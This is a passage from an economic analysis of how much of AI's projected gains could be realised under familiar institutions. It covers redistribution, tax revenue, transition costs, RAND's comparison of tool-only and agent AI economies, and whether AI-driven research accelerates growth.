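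At a labor share of 45%, most income would no longer come from work, but most people would still live mainly on wages because ownership of capital is so concentrated. So we also can't tell from that share alone whether existing arrangements for work and taxes would still fit.

The size of the GDP gain is also a poor guide to whether existing institutions can cope. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which GDP rises by 7.2%, less than the 8.3% in the substantial scenario, because AI replaces many workers without creating new tasks for them and capital is slow to expand. Holding cognitive workers' income steady would then take 84% of the gain. Existing institutions might fail badly in this case, even though they might handle the larger gain in the substantial scenario with little trouble.

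An analyst can't rely on unemployment alone either. If cognitive wages could fall freely in the extreme scenario, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42% lower. Unemployment insurance would pay out very little while most office workers lost a large part of their income. If wages were very rigid instead, cognitive pay would be slightly above its level without AI, and 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

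The supply of capital matters about as much. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9% lower than without AI if investors add little capital when returns rise, but 30% higher if they supply as much as firms want at an unchanged return. With the higher wage, the case for a huge transfer is much weaker.

### Why these scenarios don't give a familiar share

The scenarios differ in how capable AI is and how widely people use it, not in what society permits. Dividing a milder scenario's figure by the extreme scenario's, which gives 5% (1.6/32.4) or 26% (8.3/32.4), therefore doesn't give the familiar share. Outcome-conservative AI may have any level of capability, so a fair comparison has to give the familiar world the same AI as the unrestricted one.

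The model can help with that comparison if the analyst keeps AI as capable as in the extreme scenario and changes only how society uses it. Three versions give very different answers:

- Suppose governments could pay the 9% transfer by expanding existing programmes. All of the 32.4% gain would then be familiar, and the share would be 100%.
- Suppose instead that society could cope with no more displacement than in the substantial scenario, where automation removes a net 6.75% of labour tasks. In the extreme scenario AI does 90% of its work alone and creates no new tasks for people, so society would have to limit it to 7.5% of tasks instead of 30%. About a quarter of the productivity gain would remain. The similarity to 26% is a coincidence, since the 8.3% comes from weaker AI that people use more widely.
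- Suppose people used AI as widely as in the extreme scenario but mostly as an assistant. The formula for productivity gives the same result whether AI replaces a worker or helps one, so nearly all of the productivity gain would remain. GDP would still rise by less, because automation also attracts investment. RAND, a research organization, has estimated the cost of limiting AI to assistive tools with a different model.

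These calculations cover income only up to 2030. Korinek and colleagues stop there largely because their model leaves out robots. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years, so the gain could be larger after 2030. But if robots later took over physical work too, the occupations that absorb displaced office workers would also shrink, and the share of the gain that fits existing arrangements for work and taxes could be much lower.

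### How much redistribution the larger gains need

In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, published on Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that people exaggerate the problem. Labour income equals GDP multiplied by the labour share, so a smaller share of a larger economy can still leave workers better off. Suppose GDP would grow at 2% a year without AI and labour would receive 60% of it. If AI raises growth to 5% for ten years, the labour share can fall to about 45% before total labour income drops below what it would have been without AI. If growth is 10%, the share can fall to about 28%.

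Without further AI, workers in the toy country would receive 60% of $50,000, or $30,000 per person. They would receive the same amount if the labor share fell to 30% in the familiar world or to 12% in the unrestricted one.

Tabarrok applies the rule to three stylized views. A pessimist expects little growth and a labor share of 56.6%, in which case keeping workers' total income on its old path would require a transfer of 2.7% of GDP. An optimist expects growth of 4.1% and a share of 51.4%, which would require no transfer. Someone who expects growth of 10% and a share of only 22.9% would need to plan for a transfer of 5.3% of GDP. That transfer stays manageable despite the collapse in the labor share because the economy is so much larger.

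The arithmetic is right, but it protects only workers' combined income, as Tabarrok acknowledges. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total labour income hardly changes, so by Tabarrok's measure no transfer is necessary. Yet protecting cognitive workers, such as accountants, would still take 9% of GDP, because the raises that offset their losses go to other workers, such as electricians.

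*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a RAND study by Price and Suresh (2026), reports that individual income and payroll taxes supplied 84% of US federal revenue in 2024. It describes both as taxes on labour, a slight overstatement because individuals also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains. If AI replaced well-paid workers and the AI's owners kept the savings as profit, corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match those on labour. If competition made AI cheap instead, prices, profits and tax revenue could all fall. People would benefit from the lower prices, but governments would collect little of that benefit in tax.

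Korinek and Lockwood (2026) worry that revenue from taxes on labour could shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, considers this highly unlikely because it expects most displaced workers to find other jobs, and it advises against redesigning taxes in advance. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project up to $216 billion more federal revenue in 2030 under rapid AI growth. That figure does not account for a possible shift towards capital income, which the government taxes less than labour income.

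To estimate roughly how much revenue existing taxes would raise in the extreme scenario, we can assume that GDP without AI is 100 and that government takes 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income. These rates are illustrative, but they reflect RAND's finding that taxes on profits are about half as high as taxes on labour.

| | No AI | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Labour income | 60 | 59.8 |
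| Capital income | 40 | 72.6 |
| Tax on labour | 18 | 17.9 |
| Tax on capital | 6 | 10.9 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 28.8 |
| Revenue as a share of GDP | 24% | 21.8% |

Revenue rises by 4.8, so AI doesn't destroy the tax base here. It would if labour income fell sharply without much growth, as could happen in the cases RAND worries about. But cognitive workers lose about 11.6 on the same scale, and the extra revenue covers only about two-fifths of that. Raising the tax on capital income from 15% to about 24% would cover the rest. The United States taxed corporate profits at 35% until 2017, so the tax increase would be a tier 2 reform. But it could discourage investment, and wages in this model depend heavily on investment.

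The calculation assumes that other public spending doesn't grow with the economy, which is doubtful. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that an extra half a percentage point of yearly productivity growth would lower US federal debt after 30 years by 39% of GDP. Spending that grows more slowly than GDP accounts for 30 of those 39 points, and higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2. For example, pensions already being paid rise with prices rather than wages, so retired people would become poorer relative to workers.

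Governments have kept revenue, and most spending outside the largest benefit programmes, roughly stable relative to GDP. If public spending stayed at 24% of GDP in the extreme scenario, it would reach 31.8, and revenue would fall 3 short of that before the government compensated anyone. Growth makes redistribution affordable, but under existing tax rules much of the money would go to capital owners before governments could use it.

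### The cost of the transition

The gains also have to cover the harm done while people change jobs. Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* isolates the part of that harm that comes from speed by comparing two cases in which AI eventually takes over 35% of labour tasks. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slow case, and 4.4 years in the fast case.

Displaced workers need retraining, and in the main calculation the retraining system can return at most 2.6% of the workforce to jobs each year. Without crowding, a worker would need about nine and a half months on average. Fast adoption lengthens the queue and lowers the wages retrained workers can expect, because many of them enter the same occupations at once. The share of displaced workers who give up and leave the labour force, perhaps for early retirement or disability benefits, therefore rises from 8% under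 slow adoption to 26% under fast adoption.

Levy Yeyati then calculates how much AI must raise productivity for fast adoption to make up for the extra losses it causes. The break-even gain is 12.0% if only market output counts. About 8.1 points of that come from people leaving the labour force and 3.8 from time spent looking for work or retraining. Measured by welfare, the break-even gain is 7.2%, because people who stop working gain free time, which in the model is worth 58% of the earnings they give up.

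| Assumption changed | Break-even gain in welfare |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| AI eventually automates 25% of tasks | 3.8% |
| AI eventually automates 45% of tasks | 9.9% |
| Free time is worth 30% of lost earnings | 9.5% |
| Free time is worth 72% of lost earnings | 6.1% |
| Retraining capacity is twice as large | 3.4% |
| Retraining capacity is half as large | 9.0% |

When capacity is only a sixth of the main figure, the break-even gain falls back to 7.6%, because so many workers leave even under slow adoption that faster adoption does less additional damage. Levy Yeyati doesn't estimate actual capacity, so the range in the table is more trustworthy than the 7.2% figure.

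The OECD's forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold. The upper forecast, a gain of about 9.4%, justifies fast adoption when measured by welfare but not by market output. The lower forecast, about 4.1%, justifies it by neither measure unless retraining capacity is larger. When the gain is below the threshold, society is better off adopting AI slowly, so by this reasoning a restriction that slows adoption forgoes no net benefit.

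Even so, firms may adopt AI too quickly. A worker displaced at the peak of slow adoption imposes a loss on others in the queue worth 1.29 years of average earnings, and the firm that replaced the worker doesn't pay for it.

The break-even gain of 7.2% is a lasting rise in productivity, whereas the cost of speed comes only once, so an analyst shouldn't simply subtract 7.2% from a forecast gain in GDP. In Levy Yeyati's formulas, with a discount rate of 4%, fast adoption brings forward benefits worth about four and a half years of the full gain, so the break-even gain corresponds to a one-off cost of about 32% of a year's output. In the toy country, that is about $16,000 per person, or roughly four months of the familiar world's $50,000 yearly gain.

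The burden is very uneven, but that average does not reflect this because the calculation gives no extra weight to the people who lose their jobs. The calculation also applies to an economy where AI automates about a third of work, so it fits the familiar world better than an unrestricted one in which most people have stopped working.

The deduction should also depend on what the growth forecast already includes. Korinek and colleagues' GDP figures account for output lost while people are unemployed, so subtracting the cost of searching for a new job would count that loss twice. But their model keeps the size of the labour force fixed, so an analyst should still deduct the cost of people leaving it for good.

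## RAND's estimate of the cost of limiting AI to assistive tools

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), written for RAND, simulates an economy that allows AI only as an assistant and one that lets it work independently. The first gains about 3% by 2045, while the second becomes more than three times as large. In Korinek and colleagues' formula, by contrast, AI raises productivity by the same amount whether it replaces workers or assists them. Because Sytsma directly estimates what restricting AI would cost, an analyst may be tempted to use the result as the opportunity cost of keeping outcomes familiar.

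### Tool World and Agent World

In *Tool World*, AI helps human researchers but never works on its own. In *Agent World*, AI agents do any job at least as well as people, and firms can add more agents by buying more computing power. Sytsma uses the two worlds to mark the ends of a range, not as forecasts. Both start in 2025 with the same economy, modelled on the United States.

Output depends on capital (K), technology (A) and labour:

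Tool World: output = K^0.35 × (A × people)^0.65

Agent World: output = K^0.35 × (A × (people + ω × agents))^0.65

ω is the number of workers whose output one agent can match. The number of people grows by only 0.5–0.7% a year in both worlds. The number of agents depends on how much society invests in computing and how much computing each agent needs. Computing gets 15% cheaper each year until its price has fallen by 99%. From a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper computing also lets each machine support more agents. This is Sytsma's simplified way to represent AI that helps build more AI.

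Technology improves through research:

yearly growth of technology = λ × R / A^φ

R is research effort, and Sytsma sets λ so that technology grows by 0.9% in 2025. The exponent φ, about 0.45, represents the finding that new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Once technology has doubled, for example, it takes about 37% more research effort to keep it growing at the same rate. (The report prints the equation with A^φ multiplying R, but Sytsma's explanation that a positive φ makes ideas harder to find fits only if A^φ divides it.)

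The two worlds differ most in research effort:

Tool World: R = human researchers × (1 + boost from tools)

Agent World: R = human researchers + ψ × AI researchers

where ψ is how many human researchers one AI researcher is worth. Human researchers start at 0.5% of the workforce, and their share grows by 1.8% a year. Tools can make each of them more productive, but only agents can add to their number.

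The true values of most of the model's AI-related parameters are unknown, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the period from 2025 to 2045, each with a different combination of values drawn from wide ranges.

| Uncertain assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| Boost a tool gives to a researcher | 10% to 90% |
| Workers one agent can match in production (ω) | 1 to 10 |
| Researchers one agent can match (ψ) | 1 to 20 |
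| Computing needed per agent | 100 to 100,000 petaFLOP-days |
| Share of GDP invested in computing | 0.3% to 10% |
| Change in φ as agents take over research | −0.03 to +0.03 |

A petaFLOP-day is the amount of computation a machine does in one day at 10^15 calculations per second. The low end of that range, 100 petaFLOP-days, is close to what a human brain does in a working year, according to the estimate of brain computation that Sytsma uses. Sytsma labels several of these ranges "highly speculative" and the change in φ "pure speculation".

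### What the simulations found

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median yearly growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

The toy country's income is $50,000 without AI. By these averages, it would be $51,500 with tools and $184,000 with agents. Tools would therefore provide $1,500 of the possible $134,000 gain, or about 1%.

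A few explosive runs raise Agent World's average a lot. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy in 2045 is about 65% larger than Tool World's, whereas the average gap is 3.55-fold. Using the median instead of the average also raises tools' share of the gain from 1% to about 6%. The median is probably the better central estimate, because the average depends heavily on how far the speculative ranges extend.

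The gains are largest in runs where AI agents make up at least 90% of researchers. By 2045, annual growth in these runs exceeds Tool World's by more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points; the report gives different figures in different passages. When agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, the advantage is marginal. Sytsma infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

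This threshold is partly a result of arithmetic. If half of all researchers are agents, there is one agent for each human. At 90% there are nine, and at 99% there are 99, so a small rise in the share can mean a large rise in research effort. The runs with high shares also tend to combine cheap agents with heavy investment in computing. So a government can't use the threshold to work out what it would lose by capping agents at half of the research workforce.

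Sytsma also checked which assumptions best predict the growth gap. The amount of computing an agent needs matters most, but the share of GDP invested in computing and agents' research ability also matter a lot. All three are among the assumptions with the least evidence.

In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster than Agent World, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Agents in these runs are few and inefficient. The printed equation for Agent World also leaves out the boost that tools give human researchers, so researchers there seem to work without tools. A real economy with agents could keep using tools, so these runs are weak evidence that banning agents could ever raise growth.

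### How much compensation Tool World would need

Sytsma then asks how much extra value Tool World would have to provide, in safety or stability for example, to be as good as Agent World. For each run, Sytsma adds up output through 2045, discounted at 8% a year. Sytsma then reduces each world's 1,000 totals to a *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed total that a planner would consider as good as the gamble over all 1,000 runs. The curvature parameter gamma here measures the planner's aversion to risk, and a higher gamma gives less weight to runs with very high output.

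| Gamma | Extra value Tool World needs, in multiples of 2025 GDP | The same value as a percentage boost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 10% |

We can reproduce the row for a gamma of 1 by hand. Tool World's output grows by about 2% a year and we discount it at 8%, so twenty years of output are worth about 12 times the output of 2025 (11.6 to 12.3, depending on whether we discount from the start or the end of each year). Multiplying 12 by 21% gives about 2.5, which matches the table.

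The table makes sense only if the boost is a percentage of Tool World's total output. The report's text instead describes it as a percentage of Agent World's total output, which would give about 3.0 in this row. The printed equation divides Tool World's value by Agent World's, which would make the boost negative.

A 3.55-fold gap in 2045 requires a boost of only 10–23% because much of Agent World's advantage comes near the end of the period, when discounting has the largest effect. In most runs, Agent World pulls clearly ahead within 10 to 15 years. An extra $100 of output in 2045 counts for $21 today at the 8% discount rate, and would count for $55 at 3%. The main calculation excludes output after 2045.

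A simplified calculation shows how much these two choices matter. It assumes that Tool World grows by exactly 2.0% a year and Agent World by its median of 4.6%. The table gives the value of the gap in multiples of 2025 GDP.

| Discount rate | Counting output to 2045 | Counting output to 2065 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| 3% | 5.3 | 22 |

The figure of 2.9 is close to Sytsma's results for a planner with little aversion to risk. Lowering the discount rate and adding 20 years makes it almost eight times as large. Sytsma similarly extends the growth gap beyond 2045 in a footnote and finds that Tool World would need extra value worth 2.4 to 7.7 times current GDP. An analyst who quotes "1.2 to 2.8 times GDP" as the cost of restricting AI should therefore also give the discount rate and the end date.

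The report also estimates that bringing the takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60% of 2025 GDP in the median run, or about 5% per month. For a very cautious planner, giving up Agent World until 2045 would cost 1.2 times 2025 GDP. Sytsma divides 1.2 by 0.05 and concludes that safety measures would cost this planner more than giving up Agent World if they delayed it by more than about 24 months. With a gamma of 0.5, the same calculation gives 56 months.

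The 60% estimate is probably too high. Sytsma calculates it by moving every later year's output forward by a year, which also brings forward the ordinary growth that would have happened without a takeoff. At 1.8% a year, that growth accounts for nearly 20 of the 60 percentage points. Excluding it, a delay could last about three years before it cost 1.2 times GDP.

### What the estimate says about familiar outcomes

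Sytsma's Tool World limits AI's autonomy without limiting outcomes, so it would rule out an AI-run malaria campaign but permit a treatment that let people live for 300 years.

RAND's growth rates suggest that limiting AI to tools would forgo more of the projected gain than limiting income to a familiar level. Starting from the American income of $86,000 per person, the median growth rates, adjusted for population growth, give a 2045 income of about $109,000 without AI, $113,400 with tools and $187,600 with agents. Tools supply $4,400 of the $78,600 gain, or about 6%. If agents worked freely but income stayed within Singapore's present $150,000 per person, people would receive $41,000 of the gain, or 52%. The 52% doesn't account for how people would earn a living once agents did much of the work, so it is too high if their incomes would depend on new arrangements. Even so, 6% would be a poor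 estimate of the share of the gain reachable within familiar conditions.

Tools also do badly in this model partly because the model has them help only researchers. If an accountant finishes a tax return in half the time, output in Tool World doesn't rise, because AI affects ordinary work there only through new ideas. Korinek and colleagues count this kind of saving, and their modest scenario adds 1.6% to GDP by 2030, about half of what RAND's tools add by 2045.

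Sytsma assumes that tools make a researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive, a range that also looks low. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people tried to make a program for training AI run faster. Those who used Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up over the older AI, and the speed-up over working without AI was presumably larger.

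*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. For science more broadly, Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports an estimated doubling of output in computational fields with current technology, and less progress where the pace depends on laboratory work. Some of these systems work for long stretches without a person, so not all of the gain would be available in Tool World.

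But a higher boost wouldn't close the gap between RAND's two worlds. If tools doubled every researcher's productivity from 2025 onwards, Sytsma's equations imply that output in 2045 would be roughly 14% to 22% higher than without AI, depending on how far investment caught up. This calculation may overstate the effect of tools, since for a 50% boost it gives 7% to 11%, compared with Sytsma's average of 3%. To match Agent World's average, tools would have to make researchers roughly 10 to 17 times as productive. The gap is this large mainly because RAND assumes that only agents can add to the number of workers and researchers.

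Some of the model's assumptions also favor Agent World. Sytsma assumes that agents are safe, that displaced workers cause no disruption and that people and agents are perfect substitutes. If production turned out to need both people and AI, the number of people would limit growth in Agent World too. The model also has no explicit limit on energy, although some runs contain thousands of agents per person. Assuming safety is reasonable when estimating an opportunity cost, but the compensation figures can't show whether the restriction is worthwhile without a probability of catastrophe.

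### The case that tools are enough

Several advocates of limiting AI think tools would deliver most of the benefits people hope for. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, makes the fullest argument in the *Engineering the future* section of Keep The Future Human. He points out that current AI already has many unexploited uses, that narrow systems can be superhuman at particular scientific tasks, and that the world has millions of talented researchers who could use better tools. He concludes that "we may lose surprisingly little", but concedes that curing all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost".

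Aguirre doesn't estimate that cost. The argument relies partly on people still being able to build more powerful AI once they can guarantee its safety. On that view, most of the loss comes from delay, and RAND's calculation for the takeoff year may be a better guide to it than the permanent gap between the two worlds. But a later cure would not help anyone who had already died of a disease that faster AI would have cured in time.

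Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024) reported that the physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had told an audience in 2024 that artificial general intelligence was "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". Tegmark uses the term to mean smarter-than-human AI that can do virtually all tasks. The 95% in the title of a later talk, Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, is the share of Americans who, according to Tegmark, prefer tools to superintelligence, not the share of AI's benefits that tools could provide.

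The Foresight Institute's Tool AI Pathway, a scenario by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, explores whether tools could provide "many benefits" that people expect from general AI. The institute's announcement does not quantify "many".

These proposals permit much more than Tool World does, which weakens RAND's result as a challenge to them. Aguirre and Tegmark mainly object to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. They accept many systems with only one or two of these traits, including self-driving cars, which replace drivers. Tool World has no such systems, so its 3% gain underestimates the gain possible under their proposals.

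Their version of Tool AI could also take society well outside familiar conditions. Aguirre expects "huge labor displacement" even without general AI and thinks some form of universal basic income or assets will probably be necessary. If that income had to replace most people's wages, it would be a tier 3 arrangement.

### The case that agents will win anyway

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents on both cost and intelligence. His cost argument starts from *Amdahl's law*, which holds that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person causes half the delay in each of a trading program's decisions, even an infinitely fast AI could only double the program's speed. A firm therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI improves.

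Branwen also cites the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first, human partners improved the computer's play by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Human partners had begun to weaken the computer's play, even though speed was not the main problem.

The argument about intelligence is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can decide which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a question, so it should become better even at prediction, which is what tools are designed for. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience to learn when that is best, it should never do worse than a tool.

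Branwen's numbers are illustrations and don't provide an estimate for the whole economy. Amdahl's law also applies to agents. If a cell culture takes three weeks to grow, replacing the biologist who plans the experiment saves very little time. Branwen's argument supports RAND's ranking of the two worlds, but the size of the gap between them depends on how many steps people slow down.

The argument is stronger as a warning about enforcement. A firm or country that kept to tools would face constant pressure from rivals that used agents, and Branwen expects some people to use them whatever others decide. Sytsma models a single economy with no rivals, so RAND's figures estimate what everyone would give up if the restriction held. A country that kept to tools while others used agents could also lose markets and military power to them, which Sytsma's model doesn't include.

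## How much of the gain from faster science needs new arrangements

Research raises incomes and lengthens lives, so estimates of those two gains already include most of its value. Adding a separate amount for "faster science" counts the same benefits twice. In the toy country, AI adds $50,000 to income in the familiar world and $200,000 in the unrestricted one. Suppose new inventions account for $30,000 of the gain in both worlds. Adding that $30,000 again gives a familiar share of $80,000 / $230,000, or 35%, instead of the correct 25%. Checking the opportunity cost would not reveal the mistake, because both gains rise by the same amount and the difference between them stays at $150,000.

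Science needs its own entry only for benefits not counted under income or health, such as the satisfaction of knowing how life began, and for any income from research that the growth forecast leaves out. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and growth, includes research on AI hardware and software but no other research. The GDP figures in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues already include the income from new ideas, so adding it again would count it twice.

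### What a year of research is worth

Suppose a country stopped all research for one year and then resumed the same projects. Every later advance would arrive a year late, and people would be poorer in each later year by one year's growth. From this thought experiment Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, derive a simple formula:

benefit per dollar of research = (g / r) / (x / y)

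Here g is yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate and x/y is research spending as a share of GDP. With American values of 1.8%, 5% and 2.7%, each dollar of research yields $13.30 in benefits. In the toy country, a year of research costs $1,350 per person and raises income by $900 a year from then on, which is worth $18,000 today.

This calculation credits research with all growth and assumes that the benefits arrive immediately. If they take ten years on average, the return falls to $8.10. If the analyst also counts the cost of any new equipment the country needs to use the ideas, the return is between $4.00 and $5.30. Jones and Summers consider about $5 a conservative estimate. GDP leaves out most of the value of living longer, and their most cautious allowance for it raises the return from $13.30 to $15.80. The extra $2.50 belongs with the health benefits.

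All these figures are averages over the research a country already does. Extra research may achieve less, because ideas are getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimated that the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

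Korinek and colleagues build this finding into their model. In it, a permanent 1% increase in research input (the people, equipment and computing used in research) eventually raises productivity by only about 0.35%. Their equations give the following results for an immediate, permanent increase in research input.

| Research input, relative to no AI | Productivity after 10 years | Productivity eventually |
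|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +12% | +27% |
| 10 times | +68% | +124% |

If doubling research input doubled the pace of progress, productivity would be about 18% higher after ten years, and the gap would keep widening. An analyst who multiplies Jones and Summers's average return by a large increase in research will therefore overestimate the benefit.

Small increases still look very worthwhile. Jones and Summers point out that most of the benefits of research go to people who don't pay for it, so funders stop well before the returns run out. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, estimates that spending on research does 45 times as much good as giving the money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. That is less than half the good done by giving it to someone who earns $500 a year.

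Faster science also brings dangerous technology sooner. In 80,000 Hours' *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, Clancy, an economist, imagines science running 10% faster for ten years, which puts it a year ahead. If one result were a cheap new genetic engineering technology whose parts anyone could buy, people would have to live with its dangers for an extra year.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, weighs the benefits of science for income and health against the danger of engineered pandemics, using risk estimates from a forecasting tournament. The returns to science remain strongly positive if we ignore the chance that such a pandemic ends advanced civilization. If we include that chance, whether the returns are positive depends on how much the long-run future matters and on whose forecasts we believe, since the tournament's participants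 disagreed widely.

The formula from Jones and Summers can be used to estimate roughly how small a risk would cancel the gain from a year of progress. That year makes people 1.8% richer in every later year. If the extra year of danger raised the chance of losing all later income by 1.8 percentage points, the added risk would cancel the gain at any discount rate. If deaths and other losses made the catastrophe ten times as bad as losing the income alone, an increase of 0.18 points would be enough. Keeping outcomes familiar doesn't remove this risk, because people could misuse discoveries that outcome-conservative AI had made for good purposes.

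### Which stages set the pace

Existing institutions can handle much of what AI contributes to research. Mathematicians can publish an AI's proof after software has checked it, companies can test and ship AI-written code, and chemists can order a molecule that an AI designed. These uses belong in tier 1.

The later stages are slower. Cells take weeks to grow. A trial of a drug to prevent strokes has to run until enough patients have had strokes for researchers to compare the groups. Regulators then have to read the evidence, and hospitals have to find the money and train staff.

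Reviewing can become a bottleneck even in fields without laboratories. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its last two editions. In November 2026, its public list for 2027 had 1,665. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits each author to five submissions, makes submissions public under the authors' names, and requires a video of an author explaining each paper. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

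These rules change how an existing conference works without replacing it, so they are a tier 2 reform at most. Universities may have to adapt too. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reports that a group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, plus any earlier works, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

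The slow stages are weak links, which limit how much a faster stage can help. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive while everything else stayed the same:

output, relative to before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending that goes to the improved tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution across tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. With σ at 0.5, making software infinitely productive would therefore raise GDP by only about 2%. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise it by about 19% with σ at 0.3. (The paper's text says 18%.)

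The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose AI makes some of a laboratory's work ten times as productive, while the resources for the rest stay fixed.

| Share of research AI speeds up tenfold | Total output if σ = 0.5 | Total output if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| One half | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Nine tenths | 5.3 times | 2.6 times |

If the laboratory could freely move money from design to experiments, the 1.4 in the first row would rise to about 1.7. That would require more technicians and equipment, but no new kind of institution.

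Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to choose which hypothesis to test, so some weak links may remain even in work done entirely on computers. He also warns that weak links can slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. For example, an attacker who breaks into a virology lab can do harm even if the rest of science moves no faster.

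### A drug that takes twelve years

An analyst can estimate how much of the speed-up needs new arrangements by working out how far each tier would shorten a typical project. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes four years to design and eight more to go through trials, approval and adoption, and that AI makes design ten times as fast.

| | Design | Trials, approval and adoption | Total | Years saved |
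|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | – |
| Faster design, same rules (tier 1) | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Also reforms with a precedent (tier 2) | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Also approval without human trials (tier 3) | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 10.6 |

Familiar arrangements save 7.6 of the possible 10.6 years, or 72%. Discounting the drug's benefits at 5% a year lowers the share to 66%. Without the tier 2 reforms, familiar arrangements would save 34% of the possible time.

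The Covid vaccines provide a precedent for the reforms. In 2020 regulators authorized the first ones less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Companies overlapped stages they would normally have run one after another, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. Governments also spent heavily, so it would be harder to do this for every drug.

No country routinely approves drugs because an AI predicts they will work. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so the last row of the table assumes that AI's predictions have become about as reliable as trials. Until they are, skipping trials would save time but also harm patients, so not all of the 10.6 years would be a gain.

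Better drugs could shorten some trials without any reform. If a drug's effect is twice as large, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients to detect it. That would move some of the saved time from tier 2 or 3 to tier 1.

The analyst also has to classify the research result separately from the way people do the research, because ordinary laboratories and trials could still produce a tier 3 treatment, such as one that let people live for 300 years.

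### Whether faster research feeds on itself

Two models that share an author, Anton Korinek, reach opposite conclusions about research. In the first, by Korinek and colleagues, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. The second, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in this simulation becomes infinite within six years, which in practice means that it keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

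The models differ mainly in whether research improves AI itself. Korinek and colleagues assume that society spends a set share of GDP on research, so when AI raises GDP by 32%, the research budget also rises by 32%. That would eventually put the stock of ideas about 10% above its level without AI, but by 2030 it is only 0.6% above. New ideas in this model make workers more productive but don't make AI more capable, because AI's capabilities follow a path that the economists choose in advance.

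Davidson and colleagues add this missing feedback. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, and progress in one sector helps researchers in others. They also include the feedback in which higher output increases research budgets. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

To illustrate the condition with a simplified case, suppose AI does all software research, so doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The number of researchers then doubles. If each doubling of researchers improves software by only 0.35 of a doubling, the next round adds 0.12, the one after adds 0.04, and progress fades once software is about 45% better. If the improvement is 1.2 doublings instead, the next round adds 1.44 and progress accelerates. The 0.35 figure comes from the whole economy, and software research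 may well be more productive.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself, about 65% for a loop that includes better chip designs, and about 80% for one that includes building more chips. These figures are judgments, and the loops with higher odds depend more on factories, which take time to build.

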